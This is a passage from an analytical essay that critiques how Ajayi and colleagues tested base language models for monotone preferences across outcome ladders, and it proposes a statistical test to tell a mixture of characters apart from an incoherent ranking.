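The monotonicity argument leads to nearly the opposite prediction. If the base model contained many consistent characters who all agreed about the steps within each ladder, every curve would rise or stay level, however much the characters disagreed about happiness and alligators. A score of 10 per cent would then count against a fixed mixture. To explain that score, a fixed mixture would need characters who disagree about the steps too. The base model may well have some, since it learned from jokes, fiction and people who wish harm on their rivals. Its accuracy within ladders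 would be the natural evidence, but Ajayi and colleagues lacked the hardware at the time to measure it for this configuration, the only one they left out.

They also scored the base model differently, using the log-probabilities of the two answers. If the curves contain these probabilities without rounding, a fall from 0.612 to 0.611 is enough for a curve to fail. The other models' probabilities are usually multiples of 0.05, because they come from counting 20 answers, and at temperature 0 many of their curves stay flat at 0 or 1. So a dip too small to show up in those models could count as a failure in the base model.

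Other results suggest that the dips were small. A curve that only rises or only falls explained, on average, 96 per cent of the variation in the base model's probabilities. The researchers' one-sided test found a significant rise in 87.4 per cent of the curves, so the curves seem to have generally risen, with small dips. An appendix instead describes the close fit as a strong trend in the wrong direction. If each step rose independently 68 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of the curves would rise at every step, compared with 0.02 per cent if the seven values came in random order.

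Generally rising curves fit a mixture of characters. One character might choose mild happiness over the alligator, another might require great happiness, and a third might always save the alligator. As the happiness increases, more characters choose it, so the average rises gradually. But a single noisy ranking predicts the same gradual rise, so the base model's curves are compatible with a mixture but don't favor it over this simpler explanation.

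### A ladder test for mixtures

To test for a mixture, a researcher would need to sample at temperature 1, or read the probabilities, for adjacent steps as well as for each step against X. The researcher would then test whether P(4X) − P(5X) − P(45) is above zero, which it can't be for any fixed mixture. Suppose 100 trials per pair give 0.70, 0.55 and 0.03. The excess is 0.12, about 1.7 times its standard error, so it would only just be significant in a one-sided test.

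Strict monotonicity would be a poor score for such data because chance alone can make an observed curve fall. If a model chose between happiness and the alligator by coin toss at every step, its true curve would be flat, but with 20 trials per step only about 0.2 per cent of observed curves would never fall. The researcher should therefore test whether the falls are larger than chance would produce, correcting for the number of comparisons.

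The choice of ladders also matters. Twenty-nine of Ajayi and colleagues' 100 ladders concern American politics and policies, where a progressive and a conservative character might rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Ajayi and colleagues excluded outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as receiving $10 or $50, because they wanted to vary quality. But sums of money would be among the best options for distinguishing a mixture of characters from an incoherent character, since nearly every character should prefer $50 to $10.
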